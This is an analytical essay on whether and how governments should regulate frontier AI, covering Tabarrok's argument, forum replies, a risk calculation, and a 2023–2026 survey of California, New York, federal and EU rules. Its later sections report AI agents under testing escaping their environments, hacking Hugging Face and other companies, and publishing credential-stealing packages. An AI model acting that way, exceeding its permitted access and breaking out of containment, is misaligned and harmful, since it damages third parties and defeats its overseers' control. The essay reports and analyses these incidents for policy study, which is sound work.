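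He supports the first premise by pointing to public debt and to governments that subsidise fossil fuels instead of taxing carbon. But national borders may matter less than he suggests. In Jones's baseline case, the benefits to people alive today are enough to justify heavy spending on AI safety. A government that cared only about its living citizens would therefore have ample reason to act if it believed the danger was real and close. Seth Herd, commenting on the essay on the forum LessWrong, thought that few officials had understood the argument for existential risk yet. Herd wrote that officials have children and grandchildren too, and might change their minds once they understood it.

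Tabarrok mentions autonomous drones in Ukraine and Israel, and American contracts with defence technology companies, as examples of military AI. He compares AI to nuclear technology, where governments raced to build weapons while cracking down on civilian use, so the world got nuclear bombs but not much cheap nuclear power. If governments treated AI the same way, regulation might slow AI down overall but speed up its most dystopian uses relative to the rest.

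Tabarrok draws part of his evidence for the other two premises from a 2023 Senate hearing. Senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks. One of them, Richard Blumenthal, quoted a warning by OpenAI's Sam Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Tabarrok also considers the environmental movement of the 1970s a reasonable upper bound on what AI safety campaigners could achieve. That movement won laws that constrained the government itself, and one of them, the environmental-review law NEPA, now delays clean energy.

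The premises imply several predictions. Tabarrok makes the first three himself, and the others follow from his examples.

- Governments won't regulate misalignment, in which AI systems act against human interests of their own accord.
- Armies will race to adopt AI whatever rules apply to private developers.
- The early rules will mainly protect organised groups, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions.
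- Permits for AI models will burden newcomers more than established companies.
- Politicians will use warnings about catastrophe to support unrelated measures.

Not all of these predictions would count against regulation if they came true. Armies would probably want AI even if civilian rules worked perfectly, just as air forces fly dangerous missions in countries with very safe airlines. In 2026 the newsletter Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported a Pentagon deal with Google alongside early American steps to regulate the deployment of models. This fits the second prediction but doesn't show whether the civilian rules were any good. The first prediction is more informative, because a government that won't consider misalignment can hardly protect anyone from it. The politics on this point seems to have moved somewhat, since Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer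 moment* describes officials reconsidering AI safety because of a new frontier model.

### How a safety rule could raise the risk

A government might ignore the danger from AI, or regulate it clumsily, without making a catastrophe more likely. So a critic who opposes a rule on safety grounds has to explain how it would do harm. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn tried to do this in 2023 in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of four short stories. The first two feature an imaginary regulator, the AI and ML Safety Administration.

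In the first story, an engineer on a company's safety team thinks that a new model may have dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. Her manager orders her to work instead on a flaw that she must fix before the agency will approve the model. The model is slightly worse than its predecessor at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Congress wrote the rules before anyone discovered the danger she is worried about, and complying with them takes up the time of the person most likely to find it.

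In the second story, a group wants computing power for a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. The agency keeps refusing, while it approves huge requests from leading labs and defence contractors. Those organisations have long-standing relationships with the government, and the forms suit their kind of request. One of the researchers complains that the agency exists to reduce the risk of extinction. His colleague replies that a coalition whose members had incompatible goals created the agency, so he should expect it to follow procedures rather than pursue that aim.

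In the third scenario, a hit film about killer AI frightens the United States into shutting down its AI labs. Researchers move to India and Australia, and China carries on. Within one to four years, AI reaches the level it would have reached anyway, but the leading developers are now in countries that care less about safety. The safety research Americans did on weak systems in the meantime turns out to be useless.

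In the last story, a law forbids anyone to train a model with a lot of computing power without a licence. This wipes out useful open-source models, which people can download and modify, so everyone has to buy AI from the largest companies. Three of these companies eventually make more than half of the country's manufactured goods and tell the government what to do. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) also warns that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power.

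1a3orn doesn't expect all four things to happen, and made some of the stories incompatible on purpose, since a law that shuts the big labs can't also give them a monopoly. But 1a3orn expects more than one of these patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. Another forum post, *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, adds that companies would pass off dangerous new models as minor updates to avoid the cost of certifying them again, and compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX. The post concedes that in other areas where governments regulate poorly, a free-for-all would probably be worse.

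The stories show that a safety rule could raise the risk, but not by how much. An aircraft engineer could probably tell a version of the first two about aviation, yet flying is still likely to be safer with safety rules than without them. AI may be a harder case because experts disagree far more about what makes it safe, so legislators are more likely to write the wrong theory into law.

### What would happen otherwise

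Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had left OpenAI, wrote the most popular reply in the LessWrong discussion of Tabarrok's essay. He was frustrated that the essay explained the flaws of government to people who already knew about them. He wrote that supporters of regulation accept that it often goes wrong, but think that "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". He asked what Tabarrok expected to happen if nobody regulated artificial general intelligence.

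Kokotajlo was asking for the no-action baseline. The essay contains a fairly detailed forecast of what governments would do with AI, but little about what companies would do without government involvement, beyond a remark that their incentives are "far from perfect". A reader who accepts the whole forecast still can't tell whether government involvement would be worse than leaving AI to the companies.

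Another commenter, cousin_it, asked why anyone who distrusted governments for thinking only as far as the next election would trust companies that think only as far as the next quarter. Tabarrok answered that companies are better at taking the future into account, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A farmer about to retire, for instance, won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. A politician about to leave office has no such incentive. cousin_it thought this argument proved too much, since democracy would be pointless if politicians cared only about themselves.

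The farm example also doesn't transfer well to catastrophes. Buyers pay less for a farm with bad soil, so a farmer who ruins the soil bears the cost. The owners of an AI company would bear only a small part of the harm from a global disaster, and investors have little to gain from correctly predicting that everyone will die. Even if companies look further ahead than politicians, this externality remains. Tabarrok conceded that the companies' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways", but still doubted that governments would improve them.

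Kokotajlo doesn't want regulation in general either. He said he wouldn't publicly call for more of it, and he had often raised regulatory capture in conversation, once calling it the most likely outcome. At a minimum, he wanted developers to report the capabilities of their internal systems to the public, so that nobody could build AGI in secret. He also wanted them to publish what goals and constraints their systems were supposed to have, with supporting evidence. At the other extreme, he suggested that the United Nations run the world's only AGI project and let member countries vote on each major training run.

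Fear of capture can even be a reason to prefer a drastic policy. Kokotajlo liked the idea of a pause partly because it is simple. He thought more complicated proposals might be better in principle but were easier to corrupt. He worried that the then-popular approach of testing models and requiring safeguards would end up restricting everyone except the large companies that most needed restricting. This worry was part of the reason he had left OpenAI.

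### Whether supporters had thought about capture

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, sided with Tabarrok on one point. He didn't think supporters of regulation had thought much about how regulatory capture could increase the risk from AI. Orpheus16, another commenter, replied that nearly all the serious policy people he talked to could name ways in which regulation might do net harm. Ngo didn't dispute this, but explained that he hadn't seen them analyse the problem in papers, talks or even blog posts. The best-known attempt at such an analysis may have come from a critic, 1a3orn.

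Ngo also rejected the idea that it's worth trying something terrible because the alternative is even more hopeless. He quoted the researcher Scott Garrabrant's advice that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up, because their best hope is that they are wrong. Kokotajlo replied that by this reasoning nobody should operate on a patient who would probably die without surgery.

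Both are right under different assumptions. Surgery makes sense if it has a reasonable chance of saving the patient, but it can only do harm if the patient is healthy or beyond help. Garrabrant's advice therefore suits people who think that a catastrophe is coming and that regulation couldn't avert it.

Ngo thought an alliance was breaking up between people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and people who put it above 80%. The two groups used to want much the same things. But he thought the rules that the second group considered sufficient might well cause a catastrophe themselves, by leading to totalitarianism or by giving control of AI to governments less able than companies to make it do what people intend. One commenter objected that opposing regulation doesn't prevent bad government AI projects, because governments can start them without regulating anyone.

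### When people agree about the politics

Ngo's point about the alliance can be checked with a simple calculation. The numbers are invented and nobody in the discussion used them. Suppose that without a rule, the probability of a catastrophe is *p*. If a rule passes, it works with probability *q* and prevents a share *s* of the catastrophes that would have happened. Otherwise it backfires and turns a share *b* of the safe outcomes into catastrophes. The rule then lowers the probability of a catastrophe by

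*q* × *s* × *p* − (1 − *q*) × *b* × (1 − *p*)

Let *q* be 50%, and let *s* and *b* both be 20%. If *p* is 80%, the rule prevents 8 percentage points of risk on average and adds 2, so it reduces risk by 6 points overall. If *p* is 10%, it prevents 1 point and adds 9, so it increases risk by 8.

These two people agree about how the legislature and the agency will behave but disagree about the no-action baseline, which here depends mostly on how AI works and how careful its developers are. The first puts the chance of catastrophe without the rule at 80%, which leaves many catastrophes for a good rule to prevent and few safe outcomes for a bad one to spoil. The second puts it at 10%, which reverses the balance. To support the rule, the first person must think it has more than a 20% chance of working, and the second more than 90%. If a study of Congress raised both people's estimates of that chance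 from 50% to 70%, the first would still support the rule and the second would still oppose it.

The disagreement depends heavily on *b*, as the table shows. The other numbers stay the same.

| Safe outcomes a failed rule ruins | Change in safety if *p* is 10% | Change in safety if *p* is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 point | +8 points |
| 2% | +0.1 points | +7.8 points |
| 20% | −8 points | +6 points |
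| 90% | −39.5 points | −1 point |

If a failed rule ruins fewer than about 2.2% of safe outcomes, both people should support it, and if it ruins more than 80%, both should oppose it. They disagree only in between. (The calculation leaves out ordinary costs, such as paperwork, and the lives that slower medical progress would cost, which another commenter, Matthew Barnett, thought people in these discussions sometimes neglect.)

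Setting *b* equal to *s* assumes that a bad rule is as powerful as a good one, which needs an argument. If regulation merely wastes a safety engineer's time, as in the first of 1a3orn's stories, *b* might be 1% or less, and even someone who thought a catastrophe unlikely could support the rule on safety grounds. If there's a serious chance that regulation leads to permanent tyranny, *b* could be much larger. The claim that governments are short-sighted and favour organised groups is a reason to think *q* is low, but it doesn't show that *b* is high.

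Garrabrant's advice corresponds to a small *s*. With *q* at 50% and *b* at 20%, even someone who puts *p* at 80% should oppose a rule that would prevent less than 5% of catastrophes when it works. Someone might hold a high *p* and a small *s* for the same reason, such as a belief that making AI safe is too hard for companies and regulators alike.

People also disagreed about what to count as a catastrophe. Rudi C, a LessWrong user, thought human extinction would be preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state. Anyone who agrees should give extra weight to the risk that a rule might cause tyranny. But Wei Dai, who said he had arguably lived under totalitarianism, wanted a pause partly because he thought AGI made totalitarianism more likely. On his view, fear of totalitarianism counts in favour of regulation.

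### Bad by default

The calculation ignores where the rule comes from. A campaigner can't choose which rule the legislature passes, but may be able to change which rules it considers. Tabarrok also posted his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several replies were about this difference.

A commenter called tlevin thought the essay showed only that governments won't regulate AI well by default, while its title implied the much stronger claim that campaigning for specific rules does harm. Tabarrok answered that he had given reasons for the stronger claim too. Environmentalists had won the specific legal powers they asked for, and other interests had later used those powers. He also argued that persuading legislators to fear AI lends support to every proposal that might calm the fear, including nonsensical ones.

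In reply, tlevin asked why NEPA should be the model for AI rules rather than the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol and CFCs. Tabarrok would have to show either that failures like NEPA were more common than successes or that they resembled AI policy more closely than the successes do. The second claim has some support, because AI safety has no measurable target as simple as lead per gallon, and several of the campaigners' proposals involve official approval before a project can go ahead. But lawsuits cause much of NEPA's delay, and a reporting rule that gave outsiders no right to sue wouldn't carry that risk.

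Mjreard, another commenter, accused Tabarrok of failing to think on the margin. Mjreard argued that Germany's energy policy may have been bad overall, but the people who persuaded it to invest in solar research in the early 2000s did a lot of good, and they didn't have to support its restrictions on nuclear power. Without them, Germany would have had the same bad policies and less solar research. Likewise, if people who worry about catastrophes stay out of AI policy, governments will still regulate AI, but without the best ideas. Mjreard thought that if Tabarrok is right that organised groups get what they want, forming one with good aims might be the only strategy that works.

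Tabarrok called this fair but added that even specific advocacy carries risks, because most of it draws on fear of AI, which others can use to support bad policies.

Some arithmetic shows what they still disagree about. If *s* and *b* are equal, a person who puts *p* at 10% should campaign only if that raises the chance of a good rule more than nine times as much as it raises the chance of a bad one. For a person who puts *p* at 80%, it only has to raise it more than a quarter as much. Suppose that without a campaign a good rule has no chance of passing and a bad one has a 45% chance, and that with a campaign each has a 50% chance. Campaigning then adds 50 points to the good rule's chance and 5 to the bad one's, so even the person at 10% should campaign. But if the campaign also frightens legislators into making a second bad rule 10 points more likely, the person at 10% should stay at home,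 while the person at 80% should still campaign.

Mjreard and Tabarrok therefore disagree about whether legislators who hear warnings about extinction go on to support narrow safety rules or use the warnings to promote other bills. Researchers could study this, at least in principle, but one hearing at which senators talked about royalties and jobs is too little evidence to settle it.

### Soldiers and civil servants

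David Mathers thought Tabarrok was too pessimistic about officials. He asked why, if governments so reliably ignore safety, President Biden's commerce secretary had given Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, one of the top jobs at the US AI Safety Institute. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the British institute, wrote that his colleagues were looking at both misuse and misalignment, though he called the situation "contingent and precious". These examples count against a strict version of the first premise, but a new minister can reverse an appointment much faster than Congress can repeal a law.

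Mathers also objected to the argument about armies. A government can leave private AI companies alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so declining to regulate the companies won't keep AI out of weapons. If commercial labs do most of the basic research, slowing them also slows military AI, even if the government doesn't intend it.

A later essay, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (Tabarrok, July 2024), strengthens this objection. It disputes Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the US government would take over AI research as it had taken over the development of the atomic bomb. Tabarrok pointed out that armies also depend on electricity, steel and computing, but buy them from private suppliers and keep only the last few steps of making a weapon secret. He called nuclear weapons outliers and expected governments to be important customers for AI without controlling the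 industry.

If that's right, nuclear technology is a poor precedent for what regulation would do to AI. When armies buy AI from the same companies as everyone else, a rule that slows those companies would probably slow military AI too, unless it exempts military orders. Tabarrok doesn't seem to have drawn this conclusion or withdrawn his earlier essay. His April 2024 replies were still the latest comments on his forum profile in January 2026.

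### Preparing now and regulating later

The disagreement has continued over particular bills. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described people in AI safety as divided over whether a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan was good enough. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2025) makes a point similar to tlevin's about another general rule, the preference for regulating AI through Congress instead of the states. It accepts that preferring uniform federal law probably improves legislation on average, but thinks people should drop the preference wherever it stops serving its purpose.

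Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, look for policies that both sides could accept. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building their capacity to deal with it. In the calculation, this would mean raising *q* before passing a strict rule. If better-prepared officials could raise *q* from 50% to 95%, the rule would go from making things 8 points worse for the person at 10% to making them 1 point better. The person at 80% might not want to wait, since a catastrophe could happen in the meantime.

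Tabarrok would probably ask what officials will do with the extra capacity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed worldwide surveillance as a protection against dangerous inventions. In an exchange about a paper by Bostrom, Tabarrok argued that governments rarely give back powers of surveillance and enforcement. He also thought that knowing what to do was easier than getting it done. Economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, he wrote, and nearly every country still has them.

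## What governments and developers have done about frontier AI risk, 2023 to 2026

The first American law on frontier AI safety took effect only in January 2026, so nobody can tell yet whether it prevents any harm. But by the end of 2026, enough bills had been drafted, weakened, vetoed or passed to show what tends to happen to a proposal before it can become law. Several AI companies had also had serious accidents by then, which gives some idea of what developers do when few binding rules apply to them.

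The first federal rule was an order President Biden issued in October 2023. It required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most of the American bills described below use the same threshold.

### California's first bill

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological weapons or attacks on power grids. It would also have created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee these developers.

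Wiener amended the bill heavily that August. Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supported the bill. The amendments removed the proposed new agency and gave its main tasks to an existing one. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting another developer's model would have no duties. Perhaps most importantly, the state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Under the earlier text, a company that skipped a required safety test could have been fined even if nothing went wrong.

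The headline of TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credits Anthropic with the amendments. Wiener acknowledged the industry's influence, saying he had addressed the "core concerns from industry leaders" (Campus Technology, *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024). Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support but still disliked the state's power to set binding requirements for auditors (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024).

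Some amendments weakened the bill, but others strengthened it. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them only to the agency. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could be fined. Industry had asked for the "reasonable care" standard, but there was also a legal argument for it, since it is the usual standard in American injury law.

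The Assembly passed Senator Scott Wiener's bill by 49 votes to 15, according to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. By then, part of the debate rested on false descriptions of the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had misstated how certain developers had to be that their models were safe, what counted as perjury, when developers had to be able to shut a model down, and which developers the bill covered.

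Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for the most basic tasks. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

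We can't tell from Newsom's veto message whose pressure mattered. Many companies opposed the bill and got what they wanted, but that isn't enough to diagnose capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which also requires evidence that the public interest required signing the bill and that the industry caused the veto.

### California's second bill

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener based SB 53, a new bill mainly about transparency, partly on the group's recommendations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that, unlike SB 1047, the new bill didn't make large developers liable for harm their models caused.

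In July 2025 the bill briefly became stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection voted 9–0 for a version that required outside audits, despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Auditors would check every year whether developers followed their own safety plans. The audits would start only in 2030 because the committee wanted to give the small AI-auditing industry time to grow.

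The audit requirement was in the bill for less than two months before the final amendments, in September, removed it. Those amendments also cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million, let companies redact trade secrets from safety reports, and limited the duty to report code theft to cases that caused physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

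| | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 after the amendments | SB 53 before September 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Sent to a new agency | Published, with redactions | Published | Published, without trade secrets |
| Audits | Yes | Yes, under binding rules for auditors | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Penalties | For violations, even harmless ones | Only after harm or an imminent risk | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million |

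It's hard to find out who asked for each cut. Encode is one of three advocacy groups listed in California Legislature records as the source of the bill. Adam Billen of Encode testified that the final changes came from negotiations with the governor's administration and "stakeholders" (hearing transcript, CalMatters). Wiener told an interviewer in November that he couldn't recall key details of the late changes to the whistleblower provisions. The bill's supporters evidently preferred the weaker version to another veto. The Senate approved it 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

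Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that the attorney general can enforce the law with civil penalties. But without audits, the attorney general has few ways to discover a broken promise. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says enforcement depends mostly on whistleblowers and incident reports. If San Francisco Public Press is right that the whistleblower protections are weak, enforcement depends heavily on the incident reports. Transformer adds that courts might use companies' published safety plans to decide what counts as reasonable care in later lawsuits.

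California's reporting duty turned out to have large gaps. The state recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, the theft of a model and a loss of control over one, count only if somebody is killed or injured. The third, catastrophic harm, starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, requires the developer to judge whether the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A developer would often not have to report an AI agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers.

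Newsom has since ordered state agencies, in Executive Order N-9-26, to recommend a new definition. Among other changes, LawAI recommends that developers report autonomous cyberattacks and thefts of unreleased models whether or not they cause harm, which would restore part of what the September amendments removed. LawAI also wants California's emergency-services office to be able to add new kinds of incident without going back to the legislature. That would help the law keep up with the technology, but people who fear a widening rule would object to such an open-ended power.

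New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. In both states, legislators had passed or prepared stricter rules, and much of the weakening happened in talks with the governor.

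### Washington against the states

The federal government spent much of this period trying to stop states from regulating AI. Its main tool would be preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but Congress has so far refused to enact it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

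President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order. His December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. The bill died after the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" and considered the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a Republican incumbent in a state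 Senate primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to bring the bill back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after the AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it but before any court had ruled. The new version is based on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC complained that it dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But an industry lobby doesn't always win, even with White House support. In Connecticut, the governor signed a broad AI bill that CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had asked him to veto.

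The trade association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a projection that depends on separate assumptions. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. These counts support the prediction, used in the first worked example, that states will keep legislating if Congress doesn't. But they include AI bills of every kind and don't show how many of the laws conflict.

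The main federal bill changed direction within six months. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A group of 203 lawmakers from 42 states opposed the preemption. The version introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, still barred states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand.

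In between, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte, and her new version of the bill would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. In June, an adviser would reasonably have expected the bill to weaken state rules. By December that forecast had nearly reversed, much as the prospects for trucking deregulation did between 1971 and 1975. The reversal also supports Wittman's argument that politicians find it harder to serve a lobby once voters are paying attention.

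Trump has so far preferred voluntary arrangements for AI companies. In June 2026 he issued an order on voluntary testing, and in September he signed a voluntary accord with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but nobody can enforce it in court.

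### A European duty and the Hugging Face breach

The European Union has the most extensive AI law, the AI Act, and has already postponed part of it. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Omnibus, took effect in July and moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The European Commission had argued that the necessary technical standards weren't ready, and companies had lobbied for a delay. Duties for the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT have applied since August 2025.

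Incident reporting, one of these duties, soon came up in a real emergency. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, 700 of them in the attack. OpenAI reported the breach to the European regulator, though LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the law's wording may not have required a report.

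The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "serious incident", which it defines by its results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The breach could plausibly count only as harm to property, but "property" in this part of the law seems to mean physical objects, and the hackers didn't damage any. Legislators originally wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as medical software. They reused it when they added a section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

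The Commission noticed the gap and issued guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. OpenAI had also signed a voluntary code with similar wording. Neither the guidelines nor the code is binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. LawAI finds the Commission's reading persuasive because regulators need to hear about such breaches.

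The law also applies mainly to models on the European market, but the model most responsible for the breach was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. If the internal model had acted alone, the law might not have required anyone to report the incident.

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI didn't report this to the European regulator, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

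An analyst who judged the reporting duty by its drafters' intentions would credit it with covering all three incidents, but in practice it is certain to cover only one. The gap arose because legislators changed the scope of a complicated law in a hurry and missed a definition. This government failure required no lobbying and has no obvious beneficiary. It is also easier to fix than most, since the Commission could issue clearer guidelines. LawAI also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do.

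### How companies influence AI rules

Researchers have started to study influence on AI policy more systematically, mostly through interviews and documents. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. The methods they mentioned most were agenda-setting (in 15 interviews) and advocacy (in 13), while 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Such interviews show what informed people suspected before most of the current laws existed, but they can't establish how often such influence occurred.

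Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, look for what legal scholars call information capture. US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, and a company could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the expertise to answer. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They discarded short comments, mass mailings and unreadable files, then used language models to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

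Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources and a university nearly ten. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate. Businesses didn't cite their own work significantly more often than others did. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and more of those 38 were civil society groups than businesses. When businesses cited their own research, nearly two-thirds of it had not yet gone through peer review.

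This is limited evidence against information capture through public comments. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the formal arguments to their associations. The study also covers only what commenters supplied and doesn't measure how agencies used it. Tran and colleagues mention an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments involved no change to the binding text.

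More importantly, companies can bypass the comment process, and a study of public comments would miss what they do elsewhere, even if it found every comment fair. California's bill lost its audit requirement in negotiations, and the Utah bill died after a letter. Tran and colleagues themselves point to industry's advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

Controls on AI chip exports look closer to what Stigler described. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia stood to gain a great deal, while any cost to national security would be spread over everyone else. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese buyers, although none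 had shipped. But by November, members of both parties were trying to restore tighter controls through the annual defence bill, so Nvidia's gain may not last.

### What developers did without binding rules

In the exchange over Tabarrok's essay, Kokotajlo asked what would happen if nobody regulated advanced AI. The developers' conduct in 2026 is partial evidence, because no American authority could stop them from training or releasing a model on general safety grounds. They were, however, already subject to European duties, California's new law and the threat of more regulation.

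In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its best-known promise, which was to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under its new safety policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Economic models of races would lead us to expect this change, because a company that stops alone gives up its position without stopping anyone else.

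KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the accidents, which companies disclosed between July and September. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion a week earlier. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations. In August, Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company after a testing contractor mistakenly gave it internet access. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

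One developer disclosed a breach only after about four months and questions from a journalist. An effective reporting rule could have shortened that delay. But all four companies' breaches happened during tests of the models' abilities, and LawAI notes that developers lower a model's safeguards for such tests. The most popular proposal for regulating frontier AI is to require more testing, which could cause more accidents of this kind unless the rules also govern how developers contain the models they test.

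The courts may not fill the gap either. According to LawAI, the main American law against hacking arguably applies to these breaches, but judges would have to decide what it means for a company to intend something its AI did. LawAI wants Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly let their agents break into computers. Analysts who assume liability would restrain unregulated developers should allow for the chance that it wouldn't cover the most alarming incidents so far.

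In August, OpenAI halted some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Two weeks later, Anthropic said that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links that decision to agents' unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic had earlier said that it wouldn't need to pause if its safety precautions were followed, according to Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. At the end of September, OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

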